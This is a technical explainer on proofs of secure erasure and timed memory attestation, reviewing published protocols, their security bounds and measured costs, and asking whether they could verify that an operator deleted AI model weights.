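# Timed proofs of memory erasure, and whether they can verify that AI weights or data were deleted

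## How a device can prove that its memory was erased

When the operator of an AI system says that it has deleted a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model), an outsider usually has only the operator's word for it. A regulator or another party to a treaty may want stronger evidence. Inspecting the machine's memory provides only weak evidence, even if the operator agrees to it, because the operator also controls the software that displays the contents. The machine's own report of a deletion is weak evidence too. Reardon, Basin and Capkun point out in *SoK: Secure Data Deletion* (2013) that ordinary file systems "delete" a file by marking it as deleted and leave its contents in place. They also cite a study of solid-state drives in which some drives reported a successful secure erase even though the entire file system remained.

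In a proof of secure erasure (PoSE), the party that wants evidence of erasure, called the verifier, tells a device to fill its whole memory with data the verifier has chosen, then checks that the data is there. A device that can hold one terabyte, and demonstrably holds one terabyte of the verifier's data, has no room for anything else, so the verifier doesn't need to search the memory for weights. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the first such protocol, which was meant to clear any virus from small sensors without having to detect it. In principle, the same reasoning applies to weights on a server, because it depends on how much the memory can hold, not on what it held before.

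### The parties and the terms

The prover is the device, or the operator behind it, that must supply the evidence. The verifier has to assume that the prover may be cheating. "Memory" here means every place where the prover can write. Perito and Tsudik use the word for all writable storage on a device. samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a post from the firm Amodo Design about wiping AI servers, counts everything from processor registers to disks.

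The fill is the data that the prover writes over the old contents. It should be incompressible, as random numbers are, which means that no description of it is much shorter than the fill itself. If the fill were a trillion zeros, the prover could store the description "a trillion zeros" in a few bytes and use the rest of the space for other data.

Once the fill is in place, the verifier sends challenges, which are unpredictable requests for part of the fill or for a computation over it. The round-trip time (RTT) is the time between the verifier sending a challenge and receiving the answer, and the deadline is the longest RTT that the verifier accepts. A correct answer that arrives after the deadline counts as a failure. Network delay varies from one message to the next, which is called jitter, so even an honest prover's RTTs vary.

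An accomplice is another machine that helps a cheating prover to answer. Early designers assumed that the prover could not communicate with any accomplice during the protocol, an assumption called isolation. Perito and Tsudik, for instance, require complete radio silence from the prover while the protocol runs. According to Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, all software-based erasure protocols up to 2019 relied on isolation. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that enforcing it means, for example, jamming the radio channels or putting the device in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. This is practical for a sensor on a workbench, but much less so for a server that does its normal work through a dozen cables.

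### A memory of eight blocks

For example, a memory might have eight blocks of 256 bits each. The verifier sends eight blocks of random bits, and the prover is supposed to overwrite the memory with them. Then, in each round, the verifier picks a random number from one to eight, and the prover must return the block with that number before the deadline.

If the prover keeps one block of old data, it has room for only seven of the eight blocks of the fill. When the verifier asks for the missing block, the prover has to guess 256 random bits, which it has almost no chance of doing correctly. It therefore passes one round with probability 7/8, and $r$ rounds with probability $(7/8)^r$. The chance of passing ten rounds is 26%, and it takes 52 rounds to bring the chance below one in a thousand. Changing which block is missing between rounds doesn't help the prover, because the verifier picks each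 challenge independently at random.

A prover might try something cleverer than dropping a block. It could store sums of blocks, say, and hope to work out several answers from each sum. Bursuc and colleagues proved that no such scheme beats the simple one by a noticeable margin, and the core of their proof is a count. Let the memory have $m$ blocks of $w$ bits, and let the prover reserve $y$ bits for itself. The remaining $mw-y$ bits can be in $2^{mw-y}$ different states. Whatever method the prover uses to read answers out of its memory, one state gives one list of $m$ answers, and that list matches at most one fill completely. There are $2^{mw}$ possible fills, so the prover can answer every possible challenge correctly for at most a fraction $2^{-y}$ of them. For any other fill, at least one of the $m$ blocks comes out wrong, and a random challenge hits it with probability at least $1/m$.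 Hence

$$\Pr[\text{cheater passes } r \text{ rounds}] \le \left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)^r + 2^{-y}.$$

In the example $y$ is 256 and the last term is around $10^{-77}$.

The formula also shows where the method is weak. Catching one stolen block among a million, at the same risk of one in a thousand, would take about 6.9 million rounds. What a verifier can detect cheaply is a stolen fraction of the memory. A prover that drops half the fill fails within ten rounds with the required certainty, whatever the size of the memory; for a tenth of the fill the number is 66, and for one hundredth it is 688. Gil-Pons and colleagues give a figure for a small real memory that fits this well: 71 rounds on 8 kilobytes show that the prover erased 90% of it, with a cheating chance of one in a thousand. (The few extra rounds come from slack that the proven bound concedes to the cheater.)

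A small fraction of a large machine's storage can still hold an AI model. A GB200, an Nvidia AI server, has 15 terabytes of disk, according to samdorey. One per cent of that is 150 gigabytes, enough for a model of 70 billion weights at two bytes each. Running more rounds makes smaller fractions detectable. Detecting a thousandth takes about 6,900 rounds, or about seven seconds at one millisecond per answer.

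More rounds do not help if the verifier underestimates the size of the memory. A device with a hidden ninth block can keep its old data there and still pass every round. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume that the attacker changes only software, never hardware. A smaller problem is that the program that writes the fill and answers the challenges also takes up memory, which the fill cannot cover. On AI servers, samdorey expects to keep this unerased part under one gibibyte. The whole memory must also be full at the same time. If the eight blocks were split evenly between two disks and the verifier tested one disk after the other, the prover could move its old data to the first disk before the second was tested.

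### Recomputing and fetching

We have assumed so far that a prover missing a block can only guess. In practice it may have two better options, and the deadline is meant to rule out both.

One option is to recompute the missing block. If the verifier sent truly random numbers, the prover cannot recalculate any that it discarded. But by samdorey's estimate, filling a rack of servers this way would mean sending 500 terabytes, which takes two to three hours at 400 gigabits per second. The verifier usually sends a short random seed instead, and the prover calculates the fill from it by an agreed rule. This is faster, but the fill is no longer fully incompressible, because the seed and the rule are enough to reproduce it. A cheating prover could keep those, leave the weights in place and calculate each block when challenged. Designers therefore choose rules that make rebuilding a missing block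 require many evaluations of a hash function, whose output nobody can predict without computing it. In samdorey's notation, the scheme is secure if $q < \gamma$, where $q$ is the number of hashes a cheater can compute in one RTT and $\gamma$ is the smallest number needed to rebuild a block.

The prover's other option is to fetch the block. Before the rounds start, it gives an accomplice a copy of the fill, then requests the right block whenever a challenge arrives. In the toy example, such a prover is certain to pass all 52 rounds while giving up almost none of its memory. No choice of fill prevents this, since an accomplice can store random data as easily as calculated data. If the prover has any connection, the only defence is a deadline too short for it to fetch the block. Using a short deadline to show that an answer came from nearby is called distance bounding, and some contactless payment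 systems already use it to stop thieves from relaying a card's signal to a distant terminal.

### The condition on the deadline

All of this reduces to one requirement. The deadline must be longer than the slowest honest answer and shorter than the fastest dishonest one.

Write $n$ for the shortest time in which a message can travel to the prover and back, $j$ for the largest delay that jitter can add, and $s$ for the time the prover needs to read a block from memory. Let $c$ be the time to recompute a missing block and $f$ the time to fetch it from an accomplice. A deadline $\Delta$ then works if

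$$n + s + j \;<\; \Delta \;<\; n + \min(c, f).$$

Subtracting $n$ from both ends shows that a working deadline exists only if $s + j < \min(c, f)$, which doesn't depend on the distance between verifier and prover. In samdorey's account, reading from memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, and the assumed RTT of one millisecond is ten thousand times as long, so for fast memory $s + j$ is nearly all jitter.

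Suppose the shortest travel time is 1 millisecond and the jitter is at most 0.2 milliseconds, so that honest answers arrive within about 1.2 milliseconds. Consulting an accomplice 100 kilometres beyond the prover adds 200 kilometres of optical fibre to the journey, which takes light about another millisecond. An answer that relies on the accomplice can't arrive before about 2 milliseconds, so a deadline of 1.5 milliseconds separates honest answers from dishonest ones. But if the accomplice is in the next rack, consulting it might add only 10 microseconds. The dishonest answer can then arrive after 1.01 milliseconds, earlier than many honest ones, and no deadline separates the two. The verifier would have to reduce the jitter, perhaps by measuring from much closer, or isolate the prover from its neighbours.

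Dropping $n$ is valid only if a cheater cannot shorten the path, for example by placing an accomplice between the verifier and the prover who could answer sooner than the prover. Bursuc and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the accomplice be further from the verifier than the prover is. They also require that the verifier have a separate way, such as visual inspection, to know which device it is communicating with. The value of $c$ depends on the verifier knowing the fastest chip the prover could use for recomputing, and a cheating operator has an incentive to understate that chip's speed.

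### Three meanings of "erased"

Even if the prover passes every round, the deadline was sound and the verifier knew the true size of the memory, the verifier learns less than the everyday sense of "erased" implies. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) defines secure erasure to mean that every successful run includes a step at which the prover's entire writable memory equals the data held by the verifier. This definition covers only one device at one time, and the operator may load new or old data onto it a minute later.

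A second meaning is that nobody can recover the data from the physical medium, even with laboratory equipment. Both Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues state that PoSE does not aim to ensure this. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three levels of protection against recovery in the July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST. "Clearing" a medium protects its data against simple recovery through the normal interface. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the medium potentially usable. "Destroying" it makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the medium unable to store data.

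The gap between a PoSE and these standards may be modest for memory cells that the fill overwrote, because overwriting typically hinders recovery even in a laboratory, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard. Cells that the fill never reached are the larger worry. Standard commercial flash drives have spare capacity that the user cannot address. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, but only 900 are accessible, and user data may lie anywhere in the 1,024. An ordinary fill can therefore leave 124 gigabytes untouched, like the hidden ninth block in the toy example. Many drives have special commands that reach the spare cells, but relying on them requires trusting that the vendor implemented them properly.

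The two kinds of erasure also address different threats. NIST's guidance is for an owner who wants the data gone and fears that a stranger will later get the drive. A PoSE is for cases where the owner may be lying about erasing the data. A certificate of purging is worthless if the operator is lying, and even a flawless PoSE does not guarantee that a laboratory could recover nothing from the medium.

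The third meaning is that the information no longer exists anywhere. Reardon and colleagues call this "information deletion", which would require finding all copies of the data and everything derived from it, and they exclude it from their survey. PoSE does not cover it either. An operator who copied the weights to another site the day before can fill the memory honestly, answer every challenge in time and still have the model. Precautions against that have to be taken earlier, while the weights are still in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests combining security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data centre with close monitoring of the centre.

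## Filling a small device's memory with random data

Perito and Tsudik tested their protocol on the MicaZ, a wireless sensor with 648 kilobytes of total memory. Other researchers had proposed ways for a sensor to prove that its software was intact, often by timing a checksum over its memory, but several of these schemes were found to be vulnerable to attack. Perito and Tsudik's protocol instead erases the sensor's memory, and the verifier then installs fresh software. Malware on the sensor can read every key in its memory, so the protocol cannot rely on a secret already stored there.

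### A random fill and a keyed checksum

In the simplest version, the verifier, such as a laptop, sends as many random bits as the sensor's memory can hold. The sensor writes them to memory and then sends them all back. If the returned bits match the originals, the verifier sends the new software and the sensor acknowledges it. The sensor needs two routines, one to receive and write the bits and one to read and send them. The random bits cannot overwrite these routines while the sensor is running them, so the routines are stored in read-only memory (ROM), which malware can read but not alter. This version requires no assumptions about cryptography or the attacker's computing power, because a sensor without room to store all the bits cannot return them.

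The drawback is that the whole fill crosses the radio link twice. To save the return trip, the sensor can answer with a short checksum of the fill, but an ordinary hash function would be the wrong choice. It works through its input piece by piece and keeps only a short intermediate result, so a cheating sensor could hash the bits as they arrive and throw them away. Perito and Tsudik use a message authentication code (MAC) instead, a checksum that depends on a key as well as on the data. The key is the last part of the fill itself, at least 128 bits long. If the fill is $R_1,\dots,R_n$ and the key has $k$ bits, the sensor returns

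$$\mathrm{MAC}_K(R_1,\dots,R_{n-k}), \qquad K = R_{n-k+1}\dots R_n .$$

The verifier computes the same MAC from its own copy of the data and compares the two values. The sensor cannot start computing the MAC until the key arrives, so it must store all the random data sent before the key.

Malware that survives in $b$ bits of memory leaves the sensor $b$ bits short of space for the fill. To return the correct MAC, the sensor would have to start computing it early, which it can't do because the key arrives after the fill, or compress the fill, which is impossible for random bits. Gil-Pons and colleagues object that this proof is informal and doesn't specify what properties the MAC needs. The objection has some substance, because a secure MAC can hash the data without a key and use the key only at the end. With such a MAC, the cheating sensor could again hash the data as it arrives and discard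 it. HMAC, which Perito and Tsudik mostly used, mixes in the key at the start and so avoids the problem.

The same mistake is possible in a more formal proof. Cryptographers often model a hash function as a "random oracle", an idealized function that takes a whole input at once and returns a random output. Kazana (2012) points out in *Security against space-restricted physical attacks* that in this model one can prove security even for the insecure version in which the prover returns a plain hash of the fill. Kazana's remedy is to apply the hash only to short inputs, so that the prover has no long input to process as it arrives.

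Perito and Tsudik add two refinements. The first reduces the work of computing the MAC by covering only a random sample of blocks. In their example, the fill has 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes, malware occupies 51 of them, and the verifier checks 512. The chance of catching the malware is $1-(1-51/5120)^{512}$, about 99.4%. (They report 99.94%, apparently by mistake.) The second refinement is to use new software as the fill. Encrypted software looks random to anyone without the key, so the verifier can send the software encrypted and release the key once the MAC has checked out.

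### No deadline, but complete isolation

The verifier can wait as long as it likes for the MAC, because a sensor that has discarded random bits cannot compute them again. This made the method attractive compared with timed checksums, whose security depends on nobody finding a faster way to compute them.

The sensor could still get help. With the slowest MAC that Perito and Tsudik tried, an honest MicaZ needs 95 seconds to compute its answer. An accomplice with a laptop could overhear the fill on the radio, compute the MAC in a fraction of a second and send the sensor the 20 bytes to pass on. The honest time $s$ is then 95 seconds and the fetching time $f$ is less than one second, so any deadline that gives an honest sensor enough time also allows a dishonest one to fetch the answer. Perito and Tsudik therefore have to assume that the sensor is isolated, although they otherwise allow the attacker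 unlimited power.

They suggest that the verifier enforce the isolation by jamming the sensor's radio whenever the two are not communicating. Ammar, Daniels and colleagues (2018) object in *SPEED* that jamming is illegal on the standard wireless bands, needs extra hardware and can be circumvented.

### What the protocol cost on a sensor

The MicaZ radio has a nominal speed of 31,250 bytes per second, but Perito and Tsudik got about 11,000 in practice. Sending the 644 kilobytes of fill took 59 seconds. Writing to flash memory, at 60 kilobytes per second, added little time. Computing the MAC took 28.3 seconds with HMAC-MD5, 88 seconds with a MAC built from the Skipjack cipher and 95 seconds with HMAC-SHA1. A full run therefore took about 1.5 to 2.5 minutes.

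The fastest MAC, HMAC-MD5, had the longest program. It needed 21,042 bytes of ROM, compared with 13,904 for the Skipjack version, but Perito and Tsudik reported that the MicaZ's processor could write-protect only 4 kilobytes of its flash memory. Their prototype therefore showed that the method was fast enough, but most of its code sat in memory that malware could have rewritten. The program also needed up to 274 bytes of working memory, which the random data cannot occupy. Perito and Tsudik propose including those bytes in the MAC. The verifier can work out what the bytes should be because they depend only on what it has sent.

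Random data can't be compressed, so the time needed to send it grows in proportion to the size of the memory. Filling one gigabyte at the speed of the MicaZ's radio would take about 25 hours. Perito and Tsudik left open whether a protocol could achieve the same security while sending less data.

### Replacing the fill with a short seed

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010), in *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, constructed what they call uncomputable hash functions. A device with a certain amount of memory can compute such a function $H$, but a device with slightly less cannot. Kazana describes the resulting erasure protocol. The verifier sends a short random string $X$, the prover returns $H(X)$, and the verifier checks the result. With 128-bit strings, the exchange takes 32 bytes, whatever the size of the memory.

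To make the function require memory, the construction uses labels, which are hash values that the prover computes from other hash values. One example, a building block in Kazana's thesis, is a pyramid of labels. The prover derives a bottom row of $N$ labels from $X$. It hashes each pair of neighbours to get a second row of $N-1$ labels, and repeats this until a single label remains, which is the answer. An honest prover needs room for about $N$ labels, because it can write each new row over the old one.

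One can prove that a cheater needs that much memory by treating the computation as a game with pebbles. A pebble on a point of the pyramid means that the point's label is in memory. The player may remove a pebble at any time, but may place one above the bottom row only when both points beneath it have pebbles. No sequence of moves, however long, reaches the top of a pyramid with noticeably fewer than $N$ pebbles in play at once. Extra time therefore can't make up for missing memory, so this protocol needs no deadline either.

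A cheater might of course store something other than whole labels. Kazana proves that this gains only a limited amount. Suppose that labels have $w$ bits and that the cheater has $s$ bits of memory, no outside contact and at most $q$ hash evaluations. Then, except with probability $2^{-\lambda}$, its computation corresponds to a game with at most

$$\frac{s+\lambda}{w-\log_2 q}$$

pebbles. The $\log_2 q$ is slack in the proof. For labels of 256 bits and a trillion hash evaluations ($q \approx 2^{40}$), each pebble takes up at least 216 bits, so the theorem guarantees that about 84% of the memory was in use at the peak of the computation. Longer labels bring the figure closer to 100%.

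Keeping the messages short requires more computation. A pyramid with $N$ labels in its bottom row has $N(N+1)/2$ labels in total, so the work grows with the square of the memory. Eight kilobytes hold 256 labels of 32 bytes, which requires about 33,000 hash evaluations. Eight gigabytes would require about $3.6\times10^{16}$, which would take more than a year at a billion per second.

Isolation matters even more than before. To cheat in the 2010 protocol, the accomplice has to get hold of the entire fill. Here a cheating prover need only forward the 16 bytes of $X$ to a machine with more memory and wait for 16 bytes to come back. Kazana states plainly that the prover must not be able to communicate any data to the outside. (Both Ammar and colleagues and Bursuc and colleagues describe the scheme as relying on a secret key that must not leak. In Kazana's account, that key belongs to a related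 construction for protecting data with passwords, and the erasure protocol has none.)

*Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) proposes two protocols meant to avoid both problems. Their traffic grows more slowly than the memory size, and their computation grows only slightly faster than it. In exchange, they provide what the paper calls "slightly more relaxed security guarantees".

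Bursuc and colleagues later judged the relaxation more harshly. One of the protocols computes labels on a graph with far fewer points than a pyramid. According to Bursuc and colleagues, this graph is too weak to give a good bound, and the proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, or about 20 of the 644 kilobytes on a MicaZ. Nobody has shown that a cheater could keep the other 97%, but the verifier has no assurance that it was erased. The other protocol relies on a hash function that is hard to invert, and its proof assumes that the cheater cannot evaluate that function while answering challenges. Bursuc and colleagues know of no way to enforce this in practice. The hash function is public, and any prover that can answer challenges has a processor that could evaluate it.

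### Keeping the traffic and simplifying the checksum

*Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors* (Karame and Li, 2015) concluded that sending random data to old sensors by radio is faster and uses less energy than reducing traffic by having the sensors calculate the data themselves. A MicaZ sensor filled its memory by radio at 8.86 kilobytes per second, using 8.64 microjoules per byte. Calculating the data from a seed was less than one-eleventh as fast, at 0.77 kilobytes per second, and used 35.74 microjoules per byte.

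They therefore kept sending the full fill but replaced the MAC with a simpler operation. The verifier picks a secret and combines it with all the blocks of the fill by XOR, which adds bits without carrying. It sends the fill and the combined value, and the sensor must recover the secret by reversing the operation. With XOR alone, a cheating sensor could keep a running total and discard the blocks. So the verifier first rotates each block by a pseudorandom number of places, and it reveals the seed for the rotations only at the end. A sensor that has already discarded blocks must guess how far each should have been rotated. For blocks of 128 bits, Karame and Li put the chance of keeping 1,000 bits of old code undetected at $2^{-56}$ or less. For a single discarded block, their bound is much weaker, at 1/128.

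On a full MicaZ, the new checksum took 23.3 seconds and used 0.94 joules, compared with 96.6 seconds and 3.87 joules for Perito and Tsudik's MAC, a saving of about 75%, as the paper reports. These figures leave out transmission, which at the measured speed adds about 73 seconds to both, so the time saved on a whole run is nearer 43%. The new protocol's code is also smaller. According to Karame and Li, the processor could write-protect 8 kilobytes, which was enough for the critical part of their protocol (6,822 bytes) but not for the corresponding part of the older one. Their security argument is a sketch, and Gil-Pons and colleagues list the protocol among those without a formal proof.

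### A device that checks the verifier's distance

SPEED, the protocol of Ammar and colleagues, avoids both the heavy traffic and the jamming, but it gives up the central idea of a PoSE. It relies on a trusted software module, which somebody must install on the device over a physical connection before use. The module inspects each program before loading it, and rejects it if any instruction would access the module's memory. Inspection cannot check jumps whose target is known only at run time, so a modified toolchain replaces these when it builds the program with versions that the device checks as they run.

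When a verifier requests a wipe, the module first checks whether the verifier is nearby. The verifier chooses 128 random bytes and commits to them by sending their hash. The module then sends random challenges, and the verifier must combine each one with its own data and reply immediately. Light can travel 15 centimetres and back in one nanosecond, so the module can use the slowest reply to calculate an upper limit on the verifier's distance. If the limit is low enough, the module overwrites the memory and sends back a MAC over the result, using a key derived from the exchange.

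Ammar and colleagues built this on a microcontroller running at 10 megahertz. The trusted module took up no more than 4 kilobytes. Computing the MAC took 6.8 seconds with HMAC-SHA1 and 12.9 seconds with Keccak-256. The processor's clock ticks once every 100 nanoseconds, which would have limited the distance measurement to steps of 15 metres. They used a timing circuit in the radio chip instead and reached an accuracy of 3 metres.

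This distance bounding works in the opposite direction from the one a suspicious verifier needs. It stops a distant stranger from wiping the device or getting between the device and its user, but it doesn't show the verifier that the answer came from the device. For that, the verifier must trust the module to block all other communication during the wipe. The module also overwrites memory with a default value or with repeated bytes from the exchange, and both are easy to compress. A device with a corrupted module could calculate the MAC that an erased memory would give without erasing anything. SPEED may be good enough for a shared sensor whose owner is honest but whose previous user may not have been. It offers little protection against an operator who controls all the software on the machine, such as a company that says it has deleted its model weights.

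### Seven protocols on three devices

The designers had tested their protocols on different hardware or not at all, which made their performance hard to compare. Gil-Pons and colleagues implemented seven of them and compared them. Four were the protocols of 2010, 2011 (the conference version of the uncomputable functions), 2014 and 2015. The other three, by Bursuc and colleagues, use timed rounds instead of isolation. One fills the memory with random data from the verifier, and two fill it with labels calculated from a seed. Gil-Pons and colleagues left out SPEED because its isolation technique is neither open source nor fully specified.

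The provers were three microcontrollers from Texas Instruments. The F5529 runs at 25 megahertz and has no cryptographic hardware. The FR5994 runs at 16 megahertz and has a circuit for the AES cipher. The CC2652 runs at 48 megahertz and has circuits for AES and for the SHA-256 hash. A laptop about a metre away acted as verifier over Bluetooth. The researchers tried six hash implementations: Ascon, BLAKE2, BLAKE3, SHA-256 in software, SHA-256 in hardware, and an unpublished function that uses AES circuits.

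The table gives the total time in seconds for each protocol, using the fastest hash function on that device. The guaranteed share comes from the theory behind each protocol, as Gil-Pons and colleagues summarise it. They did not test it by trying to cheat and measuring how much data survived.

| Protocol | Source of the fill | Guaranteed share erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
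| Perito and Tsudik | verifier | all (informal proof) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | verifier | all (informal proof) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | seed | all | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias, graph version | seed | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random fill | verifier | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Same authors, graph | seed | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
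| Same authors, lighter graph | seed | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

The order on the CC2652 is nearly the reverse of the order on the F5529 because the chips differ in how fast their radios are relative to their processors. The CC2652 has a fast processor, but its Bluetooth 5.2 software puts every message through many layers of processing. The random fill arrived at only about 350 bytes per second, far slower than on the MicaZ eight years before SPEED, and calculating a fill from a seed was much quicker. The other two chips had weaker processors and a simple Bluetooth module with little overhead, so receiving the fill and computing less was faster on them.

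For the protocols that calculate their fill, the choice of hash function mattered as much as the choice of protocol. On the FR5994, one of the graph protocols took 8.6 seconds to fill 2 kilobytes with the AES-based function and 218.7 seconds with Ascon. Ascon was the slowest throughout, although NIST had selected it for small devices. The good times on the FR5994 depend on the AES-based function, which nobody has analysed thoroughly. With BLAKE3, the best of the established functions there, the protocol of Dziembowski and colleagues took 15.7 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds with the AES-based function.

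There is also a trade-off between speed and coverage, because a fast hash function can need a lot of code, which the fill cannot cover. On the F5529, BLAKE3 was the fastest function, but its code took up 22,796 bytes, about 16% of the chip's memory. SHA-256 needed only 2,254 bytes but took nearly twice as long to run. A guarantee of "all" in the table therefore means all of the area that the protocol tries to erase, which on a small device can be much less than the whole memory.

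For the three protocols with timed rounds, the 90% comes from using 71 rounds. The 71 rounds took 6.6 seconds on the CC2652, or about 93 milliseconds each. Three rounds would be enough to guarantee erasure of 1/32 of the memory, the same share as in Karvelas and Kiayias's protocol.

The researchers were surprised that the protocol of Dziembowski and colleagues did well, since its computation grows with the square of the memory. They attributed the result to the small amounts of memory in the test. Each run erased an array of 2 to 8 kilobytes, because a larger one risked overwriting memory that the program was using. The CC2652 has 440 kilobytes. If each protocol scaled exactly as predicted in theory, filling all of that would take about an hour and a half with the squared protocol, about 21 minutes with the protocol of Perito and Tsudik, and around 40 seconds with the lighter graph of Bursuc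 and colleagues. These estimates agree with the advice of Gil-Pons and colleagues. For large memories, if the verifier wants strong security, they recommend the lighter graph where communication takes a lot of resources and the random fill with timed rounds where it takes few. For small memories, they mostly favour the squared protocol, as long as the verifier can isolate the device.

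## Timing a computation over the whole memory

Three of the seven protocols that Gil-Pons and colleagues compared rely on timing, an idea older than proofs of erasure. In software-based attestation, a verifier tries to establish that a device holds exactly the software it should. The device computes a checksum over its memory while the verifier times it. A device with altered memory may still produce the right checksum, but it has to do extra work, and the verifier looks for the resulting delay. The same check can be used for erasure if the memory is expected to contain fill data instead of the device's normal software.

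### SWATT

*SWATT* (Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues, 2004) presented the best-known early scheme, designed for small devices without security hardware. The verifier sends the device a random number, which the device expands into a long pseudorandom sequence of memory addresses. The device reads the byte at each address and mixes it into a running checksum. The verifier can compute the same checksum from its own copy of the expected memory contents, and it knows how long an honest device needs.

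Because the addresses are random and repeat, the device needs about $n \ln n$ reads on average to reach all $n$ bytes, or roughly 160,000 for a memory of 16 kilobytes.

Suppose malware has replaced some bytes and kept the originals elsewhere. It can't predict which reads will hit the replaced bytes, so it has to test every address before reading from it. The honest loop in SWATT took 23 processor cycles, and Seshadri and colleagues calculated that even a simple test would add three. The checksum then takes about 13% longer, however few bytes the malware has changed. If an honest run takes ten seconds, the malware adds 1.3 seconds, which a verifier can notice without precise equipment. But the device must read its whole memory, and Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) point out in *SAGE* that SWATT takes prohibitively long on systems with large memories.

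### Faster code and smaller cheats

The 13% figure holds only if no program computes the checksum faster than the official one. If somebody found a loop that needed 20 cycles instead of 23, a cheating device could add the three-cycle test and finish exactly on time. It is hard to show that code is the fastest possible, and Bursuc and colleagues describe SWATT's checksum and time limits as "rather ad hoc".

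Castelluccia, Francillon, Perito and Soriente published attacks on schemes of this kind in 2009, a year before Perito and Tsudik proposed erasing the memory instead of checking it. Perrig disputed some of the findings. Jakobsson's *Secure Remote Attestation* refers to an attack that compromised every remote attestation technique proposed by then. The published attacks generally broke assumptions about the device rather than about cryptography. Designers had assumed that the checksum covered every place where code could hide, that the covered memory had no predictable contents that could be compressed, and that the bytes the checksum read were the bytes the processor was running.

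A long run creates a different problem. A cheater that tests every address pays on every read, but a better-equipped cheater might pay only when the computation touches data that it has discarded. Let one read take time $t$, let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the memory be missing, and let each read of missing data take an extra time $c$. The cheater then loses $\varepsilon c$ per read on average. Honest running times also vary, for example because a processor slows down as it gets warmer. If they vary by a proportion $\nu$, the verifier can see the cheat only if

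$$\varepsilon c > \nu t .$$

A longer run doesn't help, because the number of reads cancels out. For example, if a normal read takes 1 microsecond with a variation of 1%, the ordinary variation is 10 nanoseconds per read. If one byte in 10,000 is missing and reading it takes an extra 10 microseconds, cheating adds only 1 nanosecond per read on average.

Splitting the run into short rounds makes the delay from missing data easier to detect. A round of 100 reads takes 100 microseconds, give or take about one. A round that touches missing data takes ten microseconds longer, well outside that variation. Only about one round in a hundred touches missing data, so the verifier needs around 690 rounds to catch the cheater with 99.9% probability. That is still fewer than 70,000 reads. However, the verifier now has to detect a ten-microsecond delay in a single message, and the 200-microsecond jitter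 in the earlier network example would hide it.

*A Security Framework for the Analysis and Design of Software Attestation* (Armknecht and colleagues, 2013) suggested using many short rounds. It also gave the formal model that SWATT lacked and proved the security of a general protocol similar to SWATT. In the model, as Bursuc and colleagues describe it, an attacker with unlimited computing power prepares the device's state in advance. The device, which has limited computing power, then has to answer the verifier alone. The protocol is secure if the verifier catches, with high probability, any device that is not in the desired state.

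The proof holds only under explicit conditions. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) lists several, including that the memory content is incompressible, that the cryptographic functions behave like ideal ones, and that the time limits are right. A verifier can therefore see what to check on a particular chip, but the framework doesn't include an implementation in which anyone has checked these conditions.

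The model also assumes that the device is isolated, but Bursuc and colleagues object that a connected device could get its answer from an accomplice. A long checksum computation makes this easier because an accomplice with a faster processor has more spare time to send messages. Short rounds leave less time for this, and Bursuc and colleagues developed this idea further in their own protocols.

### Memory printing on a phone

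SWATT distinguishes a fast program from a slow one. *Retroactive Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms* (Jakobsson and Johansson, 2010) relies instead on RAM being faster than a phone's other storage. Its method, called memory printing, fills all of the phone's free RAM, so a program that is still active has to put some of the fill in the slower storage. The phone then takes measurably longer to finish.

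The method begins by copying the contents of the free RAM to flash storage. The phone then fills the space with pseudorandom data calculated from the verifier's seed, and scrambles that data with a second seed. Let $M$ be the memory, divided into $N$ pieces of 32 bits, and let $p$ be the next position in a shuffled list. At each step the phone computes

$$\text{state} \leftarrow M[(\text{state}+\text{seed}) \bmod N], \qquad M[p] \leftarrow M[p] \oplus \text{state},$$

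where $\oplus$ is XOR. Each step depends on the one before it, so the phone cannot skip ahead to a later value. At intervals it reports intermediate results and receives new seeds. At the end it computes a keyed hash of the whole memory, which the verifier compares with its own.

The list of positions deliberately jumps around. Flash storage works in large pages and blocks, and a program that read neighbouring pieces together could spread the cost of one slow access over many pieces. The jumps prevent this but hardly affect RAM. Jakobsson and Johansson give these access times for a 32-bit piece of data on the Android G1, a phone with 128 megabytes of RAM:

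| Location of the data | Access time |
|---|---|
| RAM, in the cache | 5 nanoseconds |
| RAM, outside the cache | 20 nanoseconds |
| Fast SD card | 133 nanoseconds |
| Built-in flash, reading | 1 microsecond |
| Built-in flash, writing | 2 microseconds |
| Another machine, by local Wi-Fi | 14 milliseconds |

The SD card and flash times are theoretical best cases for the cheater. If the phone first has to erase a block of the flash or the card, writing takes another two milliseconds.

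One step of the scrambling takes about 80 nanoseconds, of which 45 are memory access. At that speed, a single pass over the 33.5 million pieces of the phone's memory should take less than three seconds. Jakobsson and Johansson estimated about one minute for the phone, which presumably includes the other steps or repeated passes. For comparison, they cite Gardner and colleagues, who found that a checksum scheme by Seshadri and colleagues took more than 30 minutes on a desktop computer.

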